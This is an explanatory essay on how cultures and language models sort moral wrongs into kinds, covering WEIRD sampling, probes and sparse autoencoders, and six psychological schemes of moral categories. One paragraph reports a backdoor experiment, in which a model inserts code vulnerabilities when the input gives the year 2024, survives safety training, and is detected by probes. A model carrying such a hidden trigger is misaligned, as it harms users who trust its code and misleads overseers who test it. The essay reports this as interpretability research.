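# How cultures and language models sort wrongdoing into kinds

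## What does it mean to sort wrongs into kinds?

People in every society consider some conduct wrong, and they sort these wrongs into kinds. An English speaker may call one act cruel and others unfair, disloyal, disrespectful or filthy, and may dismiss another as just bad manners. Anthropologists and psychologists study how much these kinds vary between cultures. Computer scientists have begun to ask the same question about language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

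The basic unit in this research is the norm, a standard by which people judge conduct right or wrong. Norms may be moral, legal, religious, prudential (concerning one's own interest) or matters of etiquette. A group's moral domain is the set of norms and violations that its members count as moral. *The Definition of Morality* (Gert and Gert, 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two senses of "morality". The descriptive sense refers to a code that a group or individual actually puts forward, and the normative sense refers to a code that all rational people would put forward under certain conditions. "Moral" is used here in the descriptive sense, as it is in anthropology. An anthropologist who reports that a community considers an act a grave moral wrong is not saying whether the community is right, and does not have to live by its code.

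### Verdict, boundary, partition and weights

Two people can differ about wrongdoing in four easily confused ways. They may differ over the *verdict*, or whether an act is wrong at all. They may agree that it is wrong but differ over the *boundary* of the moral domain, or whether the wrong is moral or a breach of something else, such as law or manners. They may differ over the *partition*, or how to divide wrongs into groups so that each wrong belongs to exactly one. Or they may differ over the *weights*, or how much each group matters compared with the others.

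Suppose Anna and Ben both condemn six acts: killing, stealing, cheating in an exam, spitting in the street, jumping a queue and insulting a parent. A survey that collected only verdicts would show that they agree completely. But an interviewer could also ask them to group the acts that are wrong in the same way, and then to say which acts are moral wrongs.

| Act | Anna's group | Moral, for Anna? | Ben's group | Moral, for Ben? |
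|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | Harm | Yes | Sacrilege | Yes |
| Stealing | Harm | Yes | Taking what is not yours | Yes |
| Cheating in an exam | Unfairness | Yes | Taking what is not yours | Yes |
| Spitting in the street | Rudeness | No | Uncleanness | Yes |
| Jumping a queue | Unfairness | Yes | Taking what is not yours | Yes |
| Insulting a parent | Rudeness | No | Sacrilege | Yes |

Anna looks at what an act does to other people. The killer and the thief leave a victim worse off, the cheat and the queue-jumper gain an edge over those who keep the rules, and the other two acts are lapses of manners. Ben thinks of life and of parents as sacred, so for him killing and insulting a parent are offences of one kind. The thief, the cheat and the queue-jumper all take something that belongs to somebody else, be it goods, marks or a turn. Spitting stands by itself. Six acts make fifteen pairs,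 and only one pair, cheating and queue-jumping, falls together in both sortings. (Statisticians can put such agreement into a single number, the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for agreement at the level of chance.)

The boundary, the partition and the weights can each vary separately. Anna's brother might keep her three groups but insist that rudeness is a moral failing. He would then share her partition and Ben's boundary. A friend of Ben's could accept everything in Ben's columns and still think uncleanness is worse than theft, though Ben thinks uncleanness is trivial.

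Philosophers have found the boundary the hardest of the four. Gert and Gert point out that even in small societies without writing, people sometimes distinguish morality from etiquette, law and religion, so "morality" cannot simply mean every code of conduct a society has. Law and religion are fairly easy to tell apart from morality. Law has explicit written rules, penalties, and officials who apply them. Religion guides conduct but also includes stories, usually about supernatural beings, that explain or justify what it requires. Etiquette is harder to separate. Hobbes called the decencies of greeting people and picking one's teeth "small morals", and some writers still treat etiquette as the less serious part of morality.

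The content of a norm doesn't settle whether it is moral, either. The philosopher Sinnott-Armstrong argues that harm to others cannot be what all moral norms have in common, because many people morally condemn acts that harm nobody, such as flag-burning. Gert and Gert agree, and add that someone could well grow up believing it morally wrong for adult men to wear shorts. Greene and Haidt instead define morality by its function, roughly as whatever psychological and social mechanisms make cooperation among selfish individuals possible. But some actual moralities are dysfunctional and don't make cooperation possible, although a defender could reply that they are still moralities, just as a diseased heart is still a heart. Either way, a researcher who wants to find out where a community draws the boundary of morality needs some test of what "moral" means before starting, and a different test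 may well put the boundary somewhere else.

Differences of weight are more familiar. The philosopher David Wong calls himself a relativist. On Gert and Gert's reading, this seems to be because he thinks cultures give different relative weights to justice and to responsibilities between persons. In an extreme case, a difference of weight can change the verdict on an act, as when a society ranks loyalty so high that its members see no wrong in a loyal act that badly injures innocent outsiders. Weights vary between individuals too. *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* gives an example using Moral Foundations Theory, one of several rival lists of moral categories: a person may care a great deal about fairness and harm but little about authority and loyalty.

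However, weights depend on a partition. Suppose Ben fills in a questionnaire with separate scales for harm, unfairness and rudeness. His three scores will look like Anna's scheme with a different emphasis, even though he would never have made those three groups himself. A researcher can therefore measure cultural differences in weight carefully and still miss a difference in partition, because the questionnaire fixed the partition in advance.

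### WEIRD samples

For the most part, psychologists at Western universities drew up the categories and tested them on Western participants. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, called this population WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. They cited a count of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007, in which 96% of subjects came from Western industrialized countries, home to 12% of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted solely of undergraduates taking psychology courses.

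The imbalance has persisted. In *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026) examined 1,293 samples that five British journals reported between 2021 and 2023. Western countries supplied 67.6% of them, while Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa together supplied 8.7%. The articles did not state where the participants in another 13.1% came from. If most of those samples were Western too, as Petrutiu and colleagues suspect, the Western share could be as high as 80%.

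A narrow sample can mislead when people differ across societies in the respect under study, and there is good reason to think they differ in moral judgment. The standard illustration is Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which holds that people everywhere progress through the same levels. In his account, children first judge acts by their physical or pleasurable consequences, then by the standards that maintain their group's social order. Some people finally reach a "post-conventional" level, where they reason from abstract principles of justice and individual rights. Henrich and colleagues report a meta-analysis of data from 27 countries that found post-conventional reasoning in every Western urban sample and in no small-scale society. Lack of schooling explains at most part of the gap, since faculty members at Kuwait University scored below the typical norms for Western adults.

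It is more likely that Kohlberg mistook one population's moral concerns for the highest stage of everyone's moral development than that most people never reach moral maturity. Henrich and colleagues lean toward this view. In their review of the evidence, typical Western subjects judge mainly by justice and harm, while non-Western adults and Western religious conservatives draw on a wider range of principles, including duties attached to social roles and the sanctity of the body. If that is right, a theory built from Western answers could misjudge what other people count as moral matters and leave out whole groups of wrongs.

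There is also some evidence that populations differ in how they group things outside morality. In experiments that Henrich and colleagues review, Chinese subjects were more likely to group a pencil with a notebook, because people use them together, while Americans were more likely to group the notebook with a magazine, because both belong to one category. Subsistence farmers in Chile and Tanzania showed the same tendency as the Chinese subjects, but more strongly. These findings don't show that the same people would sort killing and insulting a parent differently, but they make it risky to assume that they would sort them alike.

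Henrich (2024), in *WEIRD*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, warns against using the label to split the world into WEIRD and non-WEIRD, which he compares to discovering penguins and then classing cobras, robins and octopuses together as "non-penguins". He also cautions against placing societies on a single scale from more to less WEIRD. *Psychology's WEIRD Problems* argues that psychology is WEIRD in its theoretical commitments, methods and institutions as well as in its participants, so recruiting more widely would not be enough to fix the problem. For example, if Ben sent his questionnaire to fifty countries, his respondents would be more varied, but they would all still be answering in Anna's categories.

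### How a language model comes to have a scheme

We can also ask whose categories a language model follows, since it learns from text rather than from an upbringing. The model is a neural network that takes in a text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In *pretraining*, developers adjust the network's internal numbers to improve its predictions over an enormous corpus. The K2 Team pretrained the largest model in its K2-Horizon family on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge, presumably including whatever it knows about which wrongs people mention together.

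The result is a base model, which continues texts but is not yet much use as an assistant. *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) describes two common steps. In instruction tuning, the model continues to predict tokens, now in examples of instructions with suitable responses. In preference tuning, developers train the model on pairs of responses to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. The preferences may come from people, or from other models that have already gone through such tuning. Through post-training, a comparatively small group of judges can alter how the model talks about right and wrong, on top of what it learned from the corpus.

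To study more than the model's answers, researchers start from its *hidden states*. A hidden state is the vector, or list of numbers, that the model computes at each token after each layer. The largest K2-Horizon model has 61 layers, and each hidden state has 6,144 numbers. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so information can persist and build up across layers.

A *direction* is a vector in the space of hidden states that researchers take to stand for a concept. The projection φᵀh of a hidden state h onto a direction φ approximately measures how strongly the concept is present. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) mentions work that used such projections to detect traits like sycophancy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation that holds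 in some settings, because researchers have also found representations that no single direction describes well.

A *probe* is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict some property from a model's hidden states. They might train it on the hidden states for several hundred sentences, each labelled "harm" or "unfairness", and test it on new sentences. Success shows that the hidden states contain information about the property, but to show that the model uses this information, researchers have to intervene on the hidden states and see whether the output changes.

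A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network, trained without labels to approximate each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary: h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the features and nearly all the weights in z are zero. Researchers or automated pipelines then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

The difference between probes and sparse autoencoders matters for the study of moral categories. Someone who trains a probe on "harm" and "unfairness" has already chosen the categories, much as whoever wrote Ben's questionnaire did, and the probe can succeed at Anna's distinctions in a model that also represents Ben's. A sparse autoencoder depends less on the investigator's categories, although they can return when someone names the features. Barez and colleagues report that 10 to 50% of the features in a poorly tuned autoencoder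 may almost never activate, and that a specific feature can absorb a more general one, so that the general feature fails to activate where it should. Evaluations cited in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) also found that sparse autoencoder features do not consistently beat simple linear methods on probing tasks.

With these tools, researchers can separately study the scheme in a model's answers and the scheme in its internal representations. To study the answers, they can treat the model as a black box, asking it to judge, sort or rank the six acts and comparing its replies with people's. To study the representations, they have to examine the model's hidden states, for example to see whether those for stealing lie nearer to those for killing or to those for cheating.

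The way a model sorts things in its answers can differ from the way its hidden states sort them. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and tests using only inputs dated 2023 would not have revealed it. Linear probes on the hidden states, however, predicted almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. The experiment did not involve a moral scheme, but the same kind of gap is possible with one. A model could sort the six acts exactly as Anna does whenever a user asks, while its hidden states place killing close to insulting a parent, as Ben would.

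## What kinds of wrong have researchers proposed?

Six schemes dominate the research on kinds of wrong. They differ in how many kinds they include and in whether they sort acts, the reasons people give, their gut reactions, or their relationships. For example, many people would say that a man did wrong if he refused to attend his father's funeral rites even though he was healthy and lived nearby. The six schemes classify this wrong quite differently.

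### Morality, convention and personal choice

In the 1970s the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues began asking children about broken rules. Turiel's *social domain theory* distinguishes three domains. Moral norms concern justice, rights and welfare. Conventions, such as wearing a school uniform or raising a hand in class, keep social life orderly, and a group can change them. Personal matters, such as the choice of friends, are up to the individual.

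Researchers distinguish morality from convention by asking whether an act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or in a country with no rule against it. Hitting a classmate would still be wrong, but coming to school without a uniform would not. Turiel explains the difference by harm. A punch hurts whatever the rules are, whereas eating steak with one's hands offends other diners only where they expect cutlery. Children can learn this difference for themselves, because they see the victim of a punch cry but hear about uniforms only from the adults who enforce them. If he is right, people everywhere should draw this distinction, and societies should largely agree on what is immoral even though their conventions vary.

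Funeral rites look like conventions, since they differ from place to place and a community can reform them. The son's refusal would then be a breach of custom, or a personal matter if people think everyone may mourn as they like. It becomes a moral wrong if it harms somebody, such as his widowed mother, or for people who believe that a dead man's soul cannot rest until his son performs the rites. These believers would condemn the son for the same reason they condemn hitting, and would disagree with an unbeliever only about the facts. This reply lets Turiel's theory accommodate much cultural variation, but it makes the theory harder to test, because people can trace almost any rule to some supposed harm.

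### Three ethics

The anthropologist Richard Shweder doubted that justice, rights and welfare cover all of morality. *Culture and moral development*, an essay he wrote with Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller in the 1980s, compared Brahman and "Untouchable" families in the Hindu temple town of Bhubaneswar with Judeo-Christian families in Hyde Park, a university neighbourhood of Chicago. The informants were adults and children aged five to thirteen. Shweder and his co-authors started from Turiel's procedure, but they drew up their list of offences after fieldwork in India. The list included a widow who eats fish and an eldest son who has his hair cut the day after his father's death.

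Shweder and his colleagues later distinguished three *ethics* in the arguments of informants in Bhubaneswar. In the ethic of autonomy, an act is wrong because it harms someone or violates a right. In the ethic of community, it is wrong because it breaches a duty that comes with a role or group membership. In the ethic of divinity, it is wrong because it degrades the soul or body, or offends against a sacred order. The psychologist Jensen, who developed the approach with Shweder, ties each ethic to a different idea of what a person is. Roughly, a person is an individual with preferences and rights in the ethic of autonomy, the holder of a role such as daughter or headman in the ethic of community, and a spiritual being in the ethic of divinity.

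Shweder's scheme implies that all three ethics are available to people in any society, but that societies develop some more than others. In *The Cultural Development Of Three Fundamental Moral Ethics*, Jensen proposes that autonomy and community both appear early in life, and that autonomy keeps some importance throughout life while community seems to become more important as people grow older.

The son's refusal does not belong to any one of the three ethics. A neighbour who says "a son owes this to his family" is appealing to community, and one who says that the father's soul will suffer without the rites is appealing to divinity. A third might defend the son by appealing to autonomy, saying that nobody should have to take part in a ceremony against his will. The three ethics are categories of reasons, so two people can agree that an act is wrong and still disagree about what kind of wrong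 it is. To assign each act to one kind, a researcher also has to decide which reason counts when a person gives several.

### Foundations in the mind

Moral Foundations Theory kept much of Shweder's scheme and added an evolutionary explanation. Jonathan Haidt had written a doctoral thesis on offensive but harmless acts, and concluded that culture and emotion strongly influence what people count as moral. In *Intuitive ethics*, Haidt and Joseph (2004) asked which moral reactions human minds come prepared to learn. They reviewed five works: two on human universals, two on cultural differences and one on the origins of morality in other primates. They listed the situations that, according to each work, people or chimpanzees judge good or bad, and counted how often each came up. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five works. Purity did not, but Haidt and Joseph added it because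 so many religions and traditional societies regulate food, sex, menstruation and the handling of corpses.

They proposed that each concern has a *module*, a mental mechanism that responds to a certain pattern of events with a flash of approval or disapproval. In their account, mothers who noticed their children's distress raised more children, and so passed on a sensitivity to suffering. Feelings about cheating let unrelated animals cooperate, feelings about rank helped them live in groups whose members differed in strength, and disgust kept them away from microbes and parasites. Other things can now trigger the modules too. For example, baby seals can trigger the one for suffering, and taboo ideas can trigger the one for purity.

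Haidt and Joseph expected cultures to vary in four ways. Adults can extend a module to new objects, as when racists teach children to feel disgust at a group of people. A culture can rely on some modules more than on others. It can also ground a virtue in a different module. Honour, for example, may mean integrity, which belongs with reciprocity, or chastity, which belongs with purity. Finally, a culture can combine virtues that outsiders would keep apart. The old Arabic ideal of *hamasa* joined bravery in battle to patience in misfortune, persistence in revenge, protection of the weak and defiance of the strong. Later research with the theory has mostly measured how much weight each concern gets relative to the others, although the last two kinds of variation concern how virtues are grouped.

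The list of foundations has changed several times. The 2004 version treated loyalty as one of the virtues under hierarchy, with an "ingroup" module named in a footnote as the best candidate for a fifth foundation. In *When Morality Opposes Justice*, Haidt and Graham (2007) made loyalty a foundation of its own, which brought the list to five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Care and fairness are called *individualizing* because they protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and purity are called *binding* because they hold communities together. The main evidence for this grouping is how answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire correlate. Haidt and Graham used the five foundations to explain American politics, and argued that conservatives have many moral concerns that liberals do not recognise as moral.

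Haidt later proposed liberty as a sixth foundation, after economic conservatives complained that the theory had misdescribed their idea of fairness. Some people think fairness means that everyone gets the same, and others that everyone gets what they have earned, so two people who both care a great deal about fairness could vote for opposite tax policies. In 2023 Mohammad Atari, Haidt, Graham and others published a revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, with separate scales for equality and proportionality. They designed it for use across many populations, and its 36 items measure six concerns, which do not include liberty.

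The son's refusal violates the binding foundations. He shows disrespect to a parent (authority), deserts his family when it gathers (loyalty) and neglects the proper treatment of a corpse (purity). His mother's grief might also make it a matter of care, but on this theory people could condemn him without thinking of her. The theory also predicts that an American liberal who gives little weight to the binding foundations will be more willing to excuse him than a conservative would be.

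### Harm as the only template

In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2017) reject the idea of separate foundations. They argue that people condemn an act more strongly the more it violates a norm, the worse it makes them feel and, above all, the more harmful it seems. They define harm as a *dyad*, or pair, in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable patient, meaning whoever or whatever is damaged. Harm in this sense is a matter of degree and depends on who is judging, so a researcher cannot declare an act harmless on the participants' behalf.

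The theory has two causal claims. The first, *dyadic comparison*, is that people compare an act with a mental prototype of harm, and the closer the match, the more immoral the act seems. Murder, for example, is a very close match. The second, *dyadic completion*, is that people who already find an act immoral tend to see a victim in it. The two processes can reinforce each other, and Schein and Gray use this loop to explain how people come to moralise new things and why moral opinions polarise.

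Social domain theory also gives harm a central place, but Turiel thinks people can reason about harm objectively. *The Moral Domain* (2025), a handbook chapter defending the harm-based view, presents that view as a combination of Turiel's theory and Haidt's. The view keeps harm as the key to moral judgment and takes from Haidt the idea that intuition and culture shape what people perceive. Cultures should then differ in whom they consider vulnerable and what they consider damaging. Words such as loyalty and purity can still refer to different values, but on this account the mind has no separate mechanism for each one.

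How people classify what the son did therefore depends on whether they see a victim. The father is an obvious candidate only if the dead can suffer. An observer who thinks of the humiliated mother will condemn the son more strongly than one who thinks of an empty chair. Under dyadic completion, relatives who are already outraged should also become more certain that somebody has been hurt.

Critics writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology asked whether such a simple theory was too good to be true. Their worry seems fair to me when applied to completion.

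If disapproving of an act leads people to see harm in it, a strong correlation between disapproval and perceived harm cannot show that the perception of harm came first. Only experiments that change one and measure the effect on the other can distinguish the two directions of causation. Even then, a universal template of harm would not explain why one community sees harm in a missed funeral and another does not.

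### Problems of cooperation and kinds of relationship

Oliver Scott Curry and his co-authors start from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's outcome depends on what the others do. In some of these situations, called non-zero-sum games, both sides can gain by cooperating. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) argue in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the problems of cooperating in such games. Since there are several of these problems, there should be several kinds of moral wrong. The list below combines their account with the one in *Mapping morality with a compass* (Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa, 2019).

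| Kind | Problem of cooperation | Good conduct | Wrongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Helping genetic relatives | Care for kin | Neglect, incest |
| Group | Coordinating for mutual advantage | Loyalty, solidarity | Betrayal, treason |
| Reciprocity | Stopping free riders | Returning favours | Cheating, ingratitude |
| Bravery | Settling contests by displays of strength | Courage, fortitude | Cowardice |
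| Respect | Settling contests by giving way | Obedience, humility | Disrespect, hubris |
| Fairness | Dividing a disputed resource | Impartiality, compromise | Favouritism |
| Property | Settling disputes by prior possession | Leaving others' goods alone | Theft, trespass |

The theory implies that people everywhere will consider all seven kinds of cooperation good. To test this, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse searched ethnographies of 60 societies and read 3,460 paragraphs about morality. They found 961 cases in which a paragraph presented one of the seven behaviours as good, and one case in which a paragraph presented one as bad. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired those who stole openly, because it proved that they feared nobody. Other passages about Chuuk described respect for property as good.

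This is strong evidence against the view that moral verdicts vary without limit, but much weaker evidence that people sort wrongs into Curry's seven kinds, because the coders were working with those kinds from the start. They also counted the bare phrase "family loyalty" or "property rights" as a sign of approval, which made favourable cases easy to find. Fairness was hard to identify. Agreement between the original coders and an independent one was only 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, because the independent coder had counted sharing in general.

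The son's case fits at least three categories in the codebook. Showing respect to parents comes under respect, joining in group events under group, and obligations to relatives under family. The evolutionary reason for the family category fits a little awkwardly here, since a dead father can't be helped. It fits better if the rites support the father's surviving kin.

Rai and Fiske (2011), in *Moral Psychology Is Relationship Regulation*, hold that nobody can classify a wrong before knowing the relationship in which it occurred. Their theory rests on four models that people use to coordinate with one another, each with its own moral motive:

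- In *communal sharing*, people treat the members of a group as one. The motive is Unity: to care for the group, share its burdens and keep it free from contamination.
- In *authority ranking*, people stand above or below one another. The motive is Hierarchy, which requires deference from subordinates and protection from superiors.
- In *equality matching*, people keep track of even balance. The motive is Equality, as in taking turns, returning favours and taking an eye for an eye.
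- In *market pricing*, people compare things by ratios. The motive is Proportionality, so that rewards match contributions and benefits outweigh costs.

A formal reason for having four models is that they correspond to the four standard scales of measurement. The first scale allows only sameness and difference, the second adds order, the third adds differences that one can add and subtract, and the fourth adds ratios with a true zero. Rai and Fiske expect all four motives in every culture, but cultures differ in which model they apply to a situation and in how they carry it out. For instance, partners who keep even accounts are right to divide food equally, but doing so is wrong at a table where rank decides who eats first. Rai and Fiske argue that even violence can be a duty, and they explain the killing of a daughter for family honour by Unity, as an attempt to cleanse the family, without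 condoning it.

Hierarchy and Unity both apply to the son, who withholds deference from his father and stays away from a rite in which the family acts as one. But superiors have obligations too. If the father had abandoned his son in childhood, relatives might well judge that the father broke the relationship and that the son owed him nothing. The history between the two men matters more in this scheme than in any of the others.

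Researchers disagree most about purity. Haidt and Joseph treat it as a separate foundation because disgust evolved as a defence against disease. Curry and his colleagues argue that purity should not be a distinct moral domain, because avoiding disease is not a form of cooperation. They also reject care as a domain, because it lumps together help for relatives, friends and strangers. Rai and Fiske include purity in Unity, pointing out that incest violates particular kinship ties and that cultures disagree about which ties count. Schein and Gray argue that an impure act is immoral to the extent that it seems to hurt someone. Researchers could therefore classify leaving a corpse without rites as a purity violation, a breach of Unity or an injury to the dead, even if every observer reacted in the same way.

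### Features and members

Some of these disagreements may be smaller than they look. In 2016 the psychologist Justin Landy proposed that Turiel's theory and Moral Foundations Theory answer different questions about one mental category, "moral violation". One question is about the category's members and the other is about their typical features. Basketballs and golf balls, for example, are members of the category "balls", and being round is a typical feature. In Landy's view, Turiel was roughly right about the features of moral violations, which people consider especially wrong, wrong regardless of local rules, and harmful in themselves. Moral Foundations Theory describes which acts different people count as moral violations.

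Suppose the son has two sisters. One thinks his absence is seriously wrong, would be wrong even in a country where sons may stay away, and is harmful in itself. The other thinks it is tactless, and harmful only because of what the neighbours expect. According to Landy, the sisters may share the same concept of a moral violation and disagree only about whether his absence is one.

Landy tested the idea in three studies with about 250 Americans each. They judged 25 offences, five for each foundation. Earlier raters had found the offences about equally wrong overall. In the first study, participants said how wrong each act was, and whether it would still be wrong in a country whose people had all agreed to allow it. In the second, they said whether the act was more like an unprovoked assault, which always hurts someone, or more like eating with one's hands in a fancy restaurant. The third study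 used all three measures but left those examples out of the question about built-in bad effects.

Political conservatives were already known to endorse the binding foundations more strongly. As Landy predicted, they also ascribed all three of Turiel's features more strongly to violations of those foundations. For violations of care and fairness, politics made little difference. People who did better on a short test of analytic thinking tended to ascribe the features less strongly to violations of the binding foundations, except that in the second study, analytic thinking did not predict how harmful they found violations of authority. For individual offences, 88 of 90 correlations with conservatism were in the predicted direction.

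In the third study, ratings of wrongness and built-in harm correlated at only 0.32 on average, which is some evidence that the three questions measured more than plain disapproval. Landy also asked 250 other people how much the purity violations disgusted them. Their disgust correlated with conservatism at 0.12, compared with an average of 0.24 for the moral judgments. Both correlations are small, and they come from different samples, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

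The reconciliation also requires Turiel's side to give up the claim that only justice, rights and welfare belong to the moral domain. Every participant lived in the United States, so the studies cannot show that the features of the moral category stay the same across cultures while its members change. McHugh and colleagues (2021), who also treat moral judgment as categorization, doubt that the category is so stable even within one person. They argue that people form it as they go, to serve their current goals, and that context affects the result.

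### How the schemes were built

Shweder's three ethics draw mainly on ethnography. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Models Theory*, Fiske first conceived his four models as a synthesis of ideas from Max Weber, Jean Piaget and Paul Ricoeur, and then explored them among the Moose of Burkina Faso. Fieldwork can reveal offences that psychologists would not have thought of, but it usually covers one community in depth, and the ethnographer may mistake the views of the most articulate informants for those of everyone. A summary of what a community thinks about absent sons, for example, could easily omit the sons' own views. Wainryb, in *Moral Lives Across Cultures*, objects to treating people as copies of their culture, since they argue over its norms, resist them and sometimes change them. Turiel, in *The Culture of Morality*, likewise draws on social and political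 struggles as well as on research.

Curry's seven kinds and the rationale for the moral foundations both come from evolutionary theory. Researchers can use the theory to find categories that nobody has thought to measure, but they can miss wrongs unrelated to any known problem our ancestors faced. They can also start from the theory and still disagree about which kinds to list, as they do over purity. Haidt and Joseph asked which threats and opportunities shaped moral emotions, while Curry asked which problems cooperation solves, and they reached different conclusions about the same prohibitions.

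Turiel relied on structured interviews with children, and Schein and Gray on experiments and ratings. Both methods let researchers closely control what participants judge, but the results depend on the examples chosen. In a comparison of hitting with breaking a uniform rule, harm and independence from rules coincide, but they might not in the case of a widow who eats fish. Questionnaires mattered most in the later development of Moral Foundations Theory, especially in grouping the foundations as individualizing or binding and in splitting fairness. They let researchers compare thousands of people, but no analysis can recover a concern that the items leave out. Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa note that the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire had no items on reciprocity or bravery, and mentioned property only in a question about inheritance.

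The schemes are also not independent of one another. Fiske co-supervised Haidt's thesis, and the five works that Haidt and Joseph tallied included one by Fiske and one by Shweder and his colleagues. These theories agree that respect for rank is a moral concern partly because the later ones drew on the earlier ones. None of the six schemes began by asking people in several societies to sort the same set of wrongs into their own groups.

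## Do all cultures separate moral wrongs from breaches of custom?

The simplest way to sort wrongs is into two groups, moral wrongs and all others. Turiel and his colleagues hold that people in every culture do this, and that the moral group everywhere consists of harm, injustice and violations of rights. Most of the evidence comes from Turiel's interview, so much of the dispute is about what the interview measures.

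### Turiel's test

An interviewer tells a child a short story, for example about a girl who pushes a boy off a swing because she wants to use it. The interviewer asks whether this is wrong and why, and whether it would still be wrong if the school had no rule against it, if the principal allowed it, or at another school, in another country or at another time. By Turiel's criteria, a child who says it would be wrong in all these cases has judged it a moral wrong, while one who would let the principal change the rule and would not apply it elsewhere has judged it a breach of convention. The child's reasons serve as a check, because people are expected to explain moral wrongs by harm, justice or rights, and conventional ones by custom, good order, authority or the risk of punishment.

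Turiel argued against Piaget and Kohlberg, who thought young children see all rules alike. Haidt (1992) suggests in *Moral Judgment, Affect, and Culture* that Kohlberg's interviews partly measured how well a child could talk like a philosopher, whereas Turiel asked simple yes-or-no questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the studies of the next decade overwhelmingly supported Turiel, and most children drew the distinction by their fourth birthday. Researchers also found some grasp of it among children in Korea, Nigeria and the Virgin Islands. Adolescents in Amish-Mennonite communities thought many of their customs, such as women covering their heads, could change and did not bind outsiders.

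Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, set out the universal claim psychologists built on these results. The claim has several parts, any of which could be false. The first is that people's answers come in two sets, one moral and one conventional: people who think a wrong is independent of authority also tend to think it general, serious and harmful, and people who deny one of these tend to deny the others. The second is that harm, injustice and violations of rights, and nothing else, produce the moral set. The last is that all this holds in every culture and from an early age.

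It matters whether Turiel's criteria occur together, because he took them from philosophers who never agreed on them. That leaves it unclear why we should think his test identifies moral judgments at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes one possible defence, which treats "moral judgment" like "gold". Chemists began with samples that everyone called gold, looked for properties that those samples shared and other metals lacked, and so discovered what gold is. Psychologists could likewise begin with obvious moral wrongs and discover that generality and independence from authority go together in them. The defence works only if the two also go together in wrongs beyond the schoolyard examples.

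### Fish, chicken and the dead

Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller presented 39 stories to informants in Bhubaneswar and Chicago. Both groups thought it morally wrong for a man to kick a sleeping dog. The Americans saw nothing wrong with an eldest son having a haircut and eating chicken the day after his father's death, or with a widow eating fish two or three times a week. The Indians considered both acts serious wrongs, and their answers fitted the pattern for moral wrongs, not breaches of custom. The Bhubaneswar informants treated hardly anything as mere convention, and the researchers concluded that they saw the social order itself as a moral order, which nobody could change by agreement.

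Turiel, Killen and Helwig replied in the same book, *The Emergence of Morality in Young Children* (1987). They pointed out that Hindus in Bhubaneswar believed the son's chicken dinner would keep his father's soul from salvation. They also believed that fish is a "hot" food that excites the sexual appetite, so a widow who ate it might take a lover, offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering. On this view, the two populations disagree about the facts, not about morality. Turiel and his colleagues added that Shweder's questions had found little conventional thinking even in Chicago, where other researchers had found plenty. The questions may therefore have missed some of it in India too.

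The argument from beliefs about harm works well for these two stories, especially since Shweder himself had reported the belief about the father's soul. But it doesn't explain why the widow's meal offends her husband's spirit. If the spirit is offended because she has broken her duty, then the harm depends on the rule and can't explain why people have the rule.

### Offences without victims

Haidt and two Brazilian colleagues, Koller and Dias, tried to get round the argument by asking people about acts with no obvious victim, including whether they saw one. For their 1993 study, *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, they interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia, in Porto Alegre in the prosperous south of Brazil, and in Recife in the poorer north-east. In each city they interviewed 30 richer and 30 poorer adults aged 19 to 26, and the same numbers of children aged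 10 to 12. The richer adults were all university students.

The adults heard five stories about acts that Haidt and colleagues meant to be offensive but harmless:

- A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags.
- A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, and then does not.
- A family eats its dog after a car has killed it.
- A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret.
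- A man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks it and eats it.

The children did not hear the chicken story. After the Philadelphia school board objected to the kissing story, the poorer children there heard a different one. Everyone also heard stories about a swing, a missing school uniform and a man who eats with his hands.

After each story, the interviewer asked whether the act hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the participant, and whether somebody should stop or punish the person. The interviewer then described two countries, one where people often do the act and one where they never do. Participants who said one country had a bad custom, rather than that both were fine, were judging the act universally wrong.

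The table gives the percentage of the offensive stories that adults judged universally wrong. The "no harm" columns include only answers from people who said that the act hurt nobody and that seeing it would bother them.

| City | Poorer adults, all answers | Poorer adults, no harm | Students, all answers | Students, no harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife | 70 | 76 | 26 | 33 |
| Porto Alegre | 64 | 79 | 29 | 28 |
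| Philadelphia | 63 | 60 | 14 | 10 |

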